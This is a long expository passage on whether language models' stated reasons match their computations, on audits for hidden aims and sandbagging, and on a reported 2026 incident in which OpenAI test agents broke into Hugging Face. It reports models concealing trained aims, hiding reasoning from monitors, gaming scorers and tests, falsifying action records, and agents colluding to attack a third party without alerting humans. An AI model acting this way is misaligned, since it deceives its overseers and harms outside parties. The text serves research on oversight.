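Most tests of models' explanations work from outside, and many use the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
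3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

If a model switches to the professor's option and then writes only about chemistry, it has left out part of what caused its answer. Other hints, for example, put the answer in the question's metadata or presented it as leaked information the model had no permission to use.

*Lie to Me* (Richard Young, 2026) reports tests of whether models mention a hint that has changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate candour. In a further experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

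Both models date from early 2025 and are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 mostly newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 answers. He used settings that minimize random variation between answers, so that a change of answer was more likely to come from the hint.

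The share of hints that the 12 models acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so even the best model left out about one hint in ten. A model's developer and training method predicted its share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. The 25 per cent figure therefore does not apply to language models in general.

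These percentages are less exact than they look, because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. According to Young, three automated ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints about a professor's opinion, agreement between the methods was sometimes barely better than chance. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore reflect the judging method and not the models.

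Someone who asks a chatbot a question may see only its final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined the chain of thought and the answer separately in 10,506 cases where the same models had chosen the wrong option that the hint suggested:

| Hint appears in the chain of thought | Hint appears in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
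| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

About a third of the answers mentioned the hint, compared with nearly nine in ten of the chains of thought. In the extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers but in 93 per cent of its chains of thought. A forum that wants to question a company about a model's decision should therefore ask for the chain of thought as well as the answer.

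Young found these mentions by searching for keywords, such as "professor" for one kind of hint and "source" for another. This search could miss paraphrases of the hint and count unrelated uses of "source", such as in a question about energy. A model might also write "professor" without admitting that the professor's opinion changed its answer. The true share of chains of thought that disclose the hint's influence could be much lower than nine in ten.

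Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasoning without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model argues that one river is longer than another, but argues that the other is longer when someone reverses the question, it cannot have reached both answers by comparing the same two lengths. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

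Researchers can also edit the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. If it stayed the same, the written steps probably had little effect on it. Answers depended on the steps much more in some tasks than in others. Other work on models' internal activity suggests that they often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

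An incomplete chain of thought can still help people find signs of trouble, but it may not remain useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information in it.

### What models can report about their internal states

In the addition example, Claude gave a false account of what had happened inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for internal states that a model can report correctly. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

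A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in h would alter the state at the last layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J. With J they could give every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

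word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the table the model already uses to turn its last state into words, while norm and softmax only rescale the numbers. A high score for a word means that a state like h tends to make the model write it, now or later. Averaging picks out states that the model could put into words in many situations, not just in the current text. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

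The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "soccer", the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern in the model's internal state with an equally strong rugby pattern, it answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

The researchers then split the model's fuller internal representation of each concept into two parts. The part the lens could read accounted for only about 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Swapping that part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest at the same strength succeeded in 5 per cent. The model's reports therefore seem to depend on a small part of its internal state.

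In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. They wrote the start of its reply, which claimed that it had detected one. When they had planted nothing, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they planted a concept such as lightning, the model named that concept in most trials. This is good evidence that the model can name something in its internal state, but weaker evidence that it can detect whether anyone planted a thought, because the researchers had supplied that part of the answer.

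A model's reports can also fail to match its behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part the lens reads. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish, relying on something other than the swapped pattern.

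When the researchers removed the active contents of the reportable part, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. This suggests that people can learn more by asking a model about a problem it worked through in steps than about a skill it has practised heavily, and the addition example seems to fit. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) make this connection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and compare the result with choice blindness, though they add that researchers have not yet documented it well enough.

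Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will use the reportable part of the model. A recommendation about a job applicant might well involve both reportable and automatic processing. The model could compare two careers step by step while also reacting automatically to a foreign name. Its report might then look honest but cover only the careers and omit the name.

The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single-word label in the model's vocabulary, and it produces a list of words without showing how they relate. A list containing "experience" and "gap" would not show which applicant had the gap. Some lists make no sense to anyone. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, writes in the same collection of commentaries that he has reproduced the core findings on an open-weight model. This makes it less likely that they are peculiar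 to Claude. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to produce many false alarms and miss important things. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that reading this part of a model is enough to monitor it, and deliberate concealment would make monitoring even harder.

### Whether a reason must match its cause

These experiments show that a model's stated reasons are often not what produced its output. Some philosophers would reply that this matters less than it seems, because a justification is good or bad regardless of what caused the output.

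Mathematics is the best example for the view that people can judge a model's answer by its stated reasoning, without knowing how the model produced it. Suppose a model writes a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Any odd number has the form 2a + 1, where a is a whole number. The sum of 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 is 2a + 2b + 2, which equals 2 × (a + b + 1) and is therefore even. The model may have copied this proof from its training data, or worked backwards from a conclusion that the user supplied. A reader can check the steps without knowing where the proof came from, because it is valid either way. In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone discovers a result from how they justify it, and a proof belongs to the justification.

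Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it gives a false account of how the model got there. It is a good explanation if the user asked "How do I know it's right?" but not if they asked "How did you do it?"

Other philosophers say that someone who answers for conduct must give the reasons she acted on. Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without having done it for that reason. He thought the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. On this view, if the salesman's lunch tipped the doctor's decision, she has not answered for the prescription by citing only the clinical trials.

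A hiring recommendation shows why this could matter for a model. Suppose an employer asks one to choose between Anna and Omar, and somebody then swaps the names on the two files and asks again:

| | Anna's file | Omar's file | Model recommends | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | Seven years' experience, no degree | Four years' experience, a degree | Anna | Experience matters most in this job |
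| Names swapped | Four years' experience, a degree | Seven years' experience, no degree | Anna | The degree matters most in this job |

Each reason is relevant, and an employer who saw only one of the two reports would find little to object to. Together, the reports strongly suggest that the choice depended on the names. Omar has the same complaint as the applicant whom a recruiter rejected for her foreign name, and a good argument for Anna does not answer that complaint.

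Unlike a proof, a case for hiring someone is incomplete. No further fact can make a valid proof invalid, but the case for Anna could fail if the employer learned that her experience was in a different trade, or that Omar had run a department. Whoever argues for hiring her has to choose from many facts and decide how much each one counts. A reader who checks only the chosen facts will not find out if something improper guided the choice.

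So the first side is right wherever the reader can check everything the conclusion depends on. But a reader who cannot follow a 500-page mathematical proof has to rely on whoever produced it, so it matters a great deal whether the steps came from a reliable method or from working backwards from the conclusion. A proof that a computer program can check line by line avoids this problem.

The second side is right about decisions in which people are entitled to equal treatment, but it would go too far by demanding a complete match between reasons and causes. People would constantly fail that test, and Smith's account of answerability does not require it. A reasonable standard for a hiring recommendation is that the stated reasons made a real difference to it and improper factors did not. The employer can test both without examining the model's inner workings, by changing the experience on the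 file, then the name, and checking whether the recommendation changes. Tracing the computation would help mainly if there were too many possible influences to test, or if the model behaved differently when tested.

An employer might say that the cause of the model's output is irrelevant because a manager makes the final decision, checking the model's reasons against the files and adopting them as her own. This argument is fairly good if she does so carefully for both Anna and Omar, since the reasons she gives are then the ones she acted on. It is much weaker if 200 people apply and the model sends her a shortlist of five. She can check the case for those five, but the model rejected the other 195 without her considering them.

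### Being bound by a reason

A reason given for one decision should also apply to similar ones. If an employer says Anna's seven years of experience outweigh a degree, then Omar's seven years should too, unless the employer can point to a difference between the cases. Similarly, a judge who gives a reason for refusing bail can change her mind, but a later defendant's lawyer can quote her ruling and ask her to explain the change.

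A model in a fresh conversation usually has no record of what it wrote in the last one, but it may still act consistently, since a program can apply the same rule every day without remembering anything. An employer could check 100 earlier pairs of applicants in which one had more experience and the other had a degree. If the model had preferred the more experienced applicant in 95 pairs, "experience matters most" would be a good summary of how it chooses. If it had done so in 52, Omar would learn almost nothing from that reason about how the model treats people like him.

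An explanation can be consistent in this way without being faithful. Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 was false, yet it correctly predicts the answer to any sum that Claude gets right. Such an explanation may be useful to someone who wants to know what a model will do next. Chater and Myers, in their article for Warwick Business School, therefore look for systems that correct themselves when a user challenges them and take account of feedback over time, however their words relate to their internal computation.

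Some evidence indicates that training can bring a model's behavior closer to how it would describe that behavior. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, and never on how to do the task. The model then behaved better on tests of honesty, even when nobody interrupted it. Suppressing words such as "honest" in the part of its internal state that the lens reads undid some of the improvement, which suggests that the training worked partly through those concepts. The researchers do not know how widely the method would work.

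Even a perfectly consistent model would not be bound by its reasons as a judge is. A thermostat switches on at the same temperature every day, but that consistency is not a commitment. Someone who is bound by a reason owes others an explanation or a correction when they depart from it. If a model recommends Anna for her experience and then passes over Omar despite his, it will not reopen his application, though it can produce an apology.

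A model that won't be bound by the reasons it gives can still answer some questions. Its proof is an answer because it stays valid even if the model writes nonsense tomorrow. Its argument for the hiring recommendation may be worth reading, but Omar has no answer until someone commits to judging him by the same standard as Anna. The employer can do that by adopting "experience matters most" as its own rule, checking the model's recommendations against it, and reconsidering any applicant the model treated differently. If the developer replaced the model with a new version, the employer would still be bound by the rule and would have to repeat the checks.

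## A language model trained to have a hidden aim

Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 served no hidden purpose. The employer's checks on hiring recommendations also rely on the model having no hidden purpose, since they work only if it treats test cases as it treats real applicants. The possibility that a system aims to mislead the people who question it is a more serious objection to relying on its answers.

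If a developer asks a model whether it is concealing an aim, an honest model and a competent deceiver will both say no, and the deceiver's reasons will be just as relevant and consistent. The answer is therefore not evidence either way. If the developer thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance of a hidden aim, she should still think so afterwards. Further questions help only if the deceiver handles them worse than an honest model would, which becomes less likely as models get better at conversation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The questioner may learn something from how he replies, but it would be foolish to rely on it.

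The objection also applies when people answer for a system. A company that has found no hidden aim in its model could sincerely assure a regulator that there is none. Hill worries that plausible reasons can conceal an alarming process, and here they would do harm by reassuring the regulator. If the objection is right, people who put answerability first give up their only real protection, which is examining the process itself.

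### The audit of March 2025

Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude a hidden aim and asked researchers who did not know the aim to find it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the experiment.

The hidden aim was to get high scores from a reward model at the user's expense. A reward model is a program that predicts which answers people would like. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers build a reward model and train the chatbot to score well with it. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot can learn to give answers that score well but don't serve the user. Marks and his colleagues taught Claude that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They trained Claude to pursue this aim, and then to conceal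 it when anyone asked.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had a sample of its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The first three teams found the aim, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said that audits of this kind take teams of people a few days.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. The model read about all the biases, but they rewarded it for exploiting only some of them, leaving out five. This training still made it exploit those five more often, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Before they trained it to conceal the aim, an automated questioner could get it to reveal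 it. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the aim. This is good evidence for the objection, at least for direct questioning.

### What the fourth team lacked

The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so comparing them with the fourth team cannot show which made the difference. The comparison therefore does not establish that they succeeded by understanding the model's inner workings.

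Training data is a record of what the developers did. In this experiment, it included documents describing the invented biases. An auditor who found some of them could have worked out the aim by reading them, without knowing anything about the model's computations. The royal commission similarly learned what was wrong with Robodebt from old legal advice.

Access to a model's weights is useful even without looking inside, because it lets an auditor run the model in ways that an ordinary chat service does not allow. Marks told VentureBeat that when researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, the message sometimes revealed the hidden aim. Researchers call this a black-box method because the auditor uses only the model's input and output text, while white-box methods read or alter its internal states.

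According to Sheshadri and colleagues, only 1.2 per cent of the imaginary user's messages in the original experiment revealed anything about the biases. A related method, in which the model continued a text about an assistant's odd behaviour, revealed something 11.4 per cent of the time. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one revealing message. But both methods failed almost completely on the rebuilt model, so an auditor cannot count on them.

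The original researchers also used a white-box tool called a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label. They found patterns that were active when the model was reasoning about its hidden aim, even during harmless conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found one such pattern in the rebuilt model. It was active when the model processed the documents about the invented biases and when it showed some of those biases by adding pointless decimals, recommending films for no reason or urging people to vote.

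This is impressive because it links quirks that seem unrelated. But the researchers knew the aim when they picked this pattern from the 20 most active. In the original Llama model, the pattern responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemical terms, so an auditor who did not know the aim could easily have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an audit and say they are unsure whether the pattern would have helped in one.

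Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

### Later comparisons of questioning and inspection

Human auditors cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use language models as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 post by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, reports that one of these auditors found the aim in Marks's model 13 per cent of the time. The auditor tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The auditor could chat with the model, analyse data and use white-box tools, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

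In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested the methods one at a time. They trained models to use a secret (a word, a coded instruction or the user's sex) while denying that they knew it. A smaller model used each method to try to guess the secret. The best methods were black-box: the auditor wrote the start of the model's reply or made the model write the user's message. These succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the coded instruction and the user's sex, although a random guess at the user's sex would be right half the time. White-box tools also helped fairly consistently, but less.

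Hardly any method worked when the auditor asked directly for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to discuss a secret without drawing on it, so inspecting its internal state at that moment may reveal no sign of the secret. An inspector may have to examine the model while it is using the secret.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An automated auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour after each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

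| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the model's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Altering the internal state to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

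Without the helper model, the same three black-box methods did no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the auditor used them badly or not at all. Trying to make the models more honest backfired because they often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these false reports.

Other white-box tools did better, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the rest from sample conversations. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Among models trained with the weaker method, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations. Among models trained with the stronger method,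 white-box tools lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

The usefulness of white-box tools varied with the hidden behaviour. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. On one of these models, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown activity related to regulation and criticism of government, which the auditor could then ask about. Another white-box tool, in which a second model describes the first one's internal states in words, led to 14 successes, but two of the black-box methods with a helper led to 15 each. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the auditor discover this, but making the models write the user's messages led to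 15 successes in 16 attempts on one model and 14 on another.

The auditor also missed evidence it already had. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the tests it faced. The sparse autoencoder found patterns related to programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and did not discover the cheating. A human expert might have done better. So the low scores of white-box tools partly reflect the auditor's weakness, though the same is true of some black-box scores.

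Inspection looked better in an audit by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that conceal their abilities during tests, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model as a harmless one. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed abilities. In the first phase, the other team spent up to 160 working hours on them and classified only one correctly, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. The team missed one of the two concealing models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

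The auditors had relied too much on reading the models' answers. Their white-box tool was a probe, a simple statistical test for signs of deception in a model's internal state. It correctly flagged one of the concealing models and did much better than the black-box methods. But it also raised false alarms about innocent models with odd habits, and the auditors found its results hard to interpret and trust.

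In a second phase, the auditors could train the models further. Training on a single correct answer to a test question fully restored the abilities of the models that were concealing them. This is a useful safeguard because a developer can apply it without knowing whether or how a model is concealing its abilities. It was less useful for detection, since it sometimes also improved models that weren't concealing anything, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. With one team and so few models, these figures are not a reliable estimate of how often such methods work.

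### How far to trust the test models

All these researchers deliberately trained models to hide something, and models that develop hidden aims by accident might be different. The training can also matter a lot. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model only on material related to the secret, which left such obvious traces that white-box tools looked unrealistically good. They corrected this by mixing in unrelated conversations.

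A test model can also make white-box tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training a model to have a hidden behaviour often damages its other abilities. They examined 19 test models with the logit lens, a white-box tool that turns a model's internal state partway through its computation into the words it seems closest to producing. The tool revealed more about the hidden behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). White-box tools may therefore work better on an undamaged commercial model than on a damaged test model, though the correlation does not prove that the damage caused the difference.

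The damage can also make a model harder to question. Wang and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to answer only yes or no when asked whether to buy a car. When someone asked it to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. An auditor would learn little from questioning such a model, but no company would sell it as a chatbot.

### The dispute over interpretability

Amodei thinks these difficulties are a reason to work faster. In his April 2025 essay, he wrote that interpretability could become an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing lies, a desire for power and other faults. He would bet heavily on it getting there within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He also set Anthropic the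 goal of getting interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

Amodei's essay shows how far there was to go. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million patterns in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion. He cited the audit as practical experience in which several teams succeeded and some of them used interpretability tools productively, but he did not claim it proved the tools indispensable. He also opposed a law requiring scans with these tools at that stage, because nobody yet knew what companies should be required to do. He preferred to make them disclose how they test their models.

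Hendrycks and Hiscott replied the next month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A model's weights can fill terabytes, but a person can only grasp an explanation about a paragraph long. An explanation that short would have to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

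They also criticise the field's record. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model, but its pictures barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a large model that handled one task, but those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests.

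The record is a good reason for caution, but the argument about complexity is weaker against auditing. An auditor does not need a complete explanation of a model to find one hidden aim, just as a doctor can find a tumour without explaining the whole body. Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept looking inside models, but they prefer to study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, such as a pattern associated with honesty, instead of tracing individual circuits. They therefore disagree with Amodei mainly about how detailed the inner understanding should be.

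Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once accepted the argument that interpretability is the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards because a sophisticated deceiver can fake its words much more easily than its internal processes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he calls this an "isolated demand for rigor" because its proponents recognise that questioning can miss deception but do not hold interpretability to the same standard. Tools that examine a model's internals also make errors, so one that finds no deception may have missed it. He asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model.

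Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people. He still wants to use interpretability as one of several checks, because it may detect problems the others miss.

Later experiments fit Nanda's view best. In AuditBench, white-box tools sometimes helped but were never the best overall. On the models hardest to audit, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up the goal of fully understanding models in favour of work it could test on current models. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he described as simple and boring.

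Hendrycks and Hiscott were right that sparse autoencoders would often disappoint, but AuditBench gives only mixed support to their alternative. Altering broad patterns of activity was among the most helpful white-box methods when the patterns came from confessions, and the most harmful when they came from honest and dishonest answers. Amodei's deadline has not yet passed, but AuditBench suggests that public tools are far from meeting his goal. However, the researchers used a fairly weak auditor and say further work could improve the results. Anthropic may also have better tools for its own models.

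### Whether inner understanding is necessary

In the March 2025 audit, the team with the least access failed, which suggests that more access helped. To show that inner understanding was necessary, the researchers would have needed a team with the training data and full freedom to run the model, but no view of its internal states. If that team had failed and another had succeeded by also inspecting those states, the inspection thesis would have strong support. AuditBench comes closer to this comparison, though without the training data, and its best black-box methods beat its white-box tools.

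But AuditBench does not refute the inspection thesis, because its researchers put the hidden behaviours there themselves. The models learned each behaviour from documents that described it or conversations that acted it out, and making a model continue texts or write a user's messages can bring out this material. If an aim arose by accident during training, there might be no such material, and reading the training data might not help either. A commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that companies work much harder than these researchers to make their models sound friendly. A commercial model's answers may therefore reveal less than a test model's, though its internal states may still reveal a good deal.

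No method available now can certify that a model has no hidden aim. Marks suggested to VentureBeat that a company could give a model to people who are very good at finding hidden aims, and that their failure to find one would provide "some assurance". A simple formula shows how much. Let p be the chance of a hidden aim before the audit and s the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance of a hidden aim after it finds nothing is:

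p × (1 − s) / (p × (1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose the developer starts with a 10 per cent chance and the audit works as well as some of those in AuditBench:

| Audit | Chance of finding a hidden aim | Chance that one remains after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a perfect deceiver | 0% | 10% |
| Average tool on the hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best black-box tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |

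Even the best of these only roughly halves the risk. To get it below 1 per cent, the audit would have to find more than nine hidden aims in ten. Two different audits might achieve this together, since if each misses 30 per cent of hidden aims and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9 per cent. But if both miss the same hidden aims, the second audit adds nothing, and AuditBench's hardest models resisted every kind of tool. That is why Nanda values interpretability for catching what other checks miss. A white-box tool that finds fewer hidden aims than questioning may still be worth using if it finds different ones.

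A company that relies on a white-box tool still has to explain the result to others. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had a correct warning from their probe and did not know whether to believe it, and a regulator with less expertise would find such a warning harder to judge. The regulator could ask how many models with known hidden aims the auditors had found with the same tools, how many models without hidden aims they had wrongly flagged, and whether the test models resembled the one on sale. She could judge the answers without understanding the model's inner workings, provided the company had done the tests.

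## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

Auditors usually look for a hidden aim before a model has harmed anyone, but in July 2026 investigators had to work back from damage already done. Several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools.) OpenAI had not told the agents to do this, and did not connect them with the break-in until a week after it ended.

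### From the first warning to the August reports

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's technical report supplies most of this chronology:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
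|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving one another notes on a shared internal server, and an OpenAI team sees one of them doing it |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents using the server this way in a test, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings the server down. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
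| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown AI agent |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it did not know which model was behind the intrusion when it announced it. The two companies identified the intruder without needing to know how the models worked inside. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in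 its own investigation.

### What the agents did and wrote

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws mainly on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning.

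About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents exchanged questions, credentials, software and ways to cheat on the test. They also assigned one another tasks and could veto one another's plans. One agent asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

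The agents had little need to attack anyone. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret piece of text as proof that it had broken into the target program. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task. They held back from using it because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI was not running this check, so they could have submitted the text.

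The agents' false belief about the scorer explains days of activity that would otherwise seem pointless. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. This explanation takes Dennett's intentional stance and requires no knowledge of the model's internal computations.

### How far to trust the motive

METR presents this motive as an inference, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer. To examine it, the investigators took 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons each had written down. An agent could have several:

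| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main reason appeared to be the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail. METR also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, which is a reason to doubt its summaries, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose.

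Even perfect labels would describe only the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out what caused an action. In this case, the agents' behaviour gives some support to what they wrote. Several risked failing their own tasks to send the others information about the scorer, which would make little sense if each was only looking for its own answer.

OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's version fits the evidence better, because many of the agents could already produce the secret text and had concluded that their tasks had no genuine solution. But the two motives are hard to separate, as METR acknowledges, since an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt both for its solution and for what it revealed about the scoring.

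Early impressions were even less certain. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR later found that agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

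In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of an action. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seemed to want to fool the scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out subtler forgeries. The investigators also checked for gaps in the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity.

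Neither report bases its findings on an analysis of the models' internal states. The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. This precaution was sensible, but it kept METR from testing whether new agents given the same tasks would still try to break out if they had no message board or were told truthfully how the scorer worked.

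### Causes outside the model

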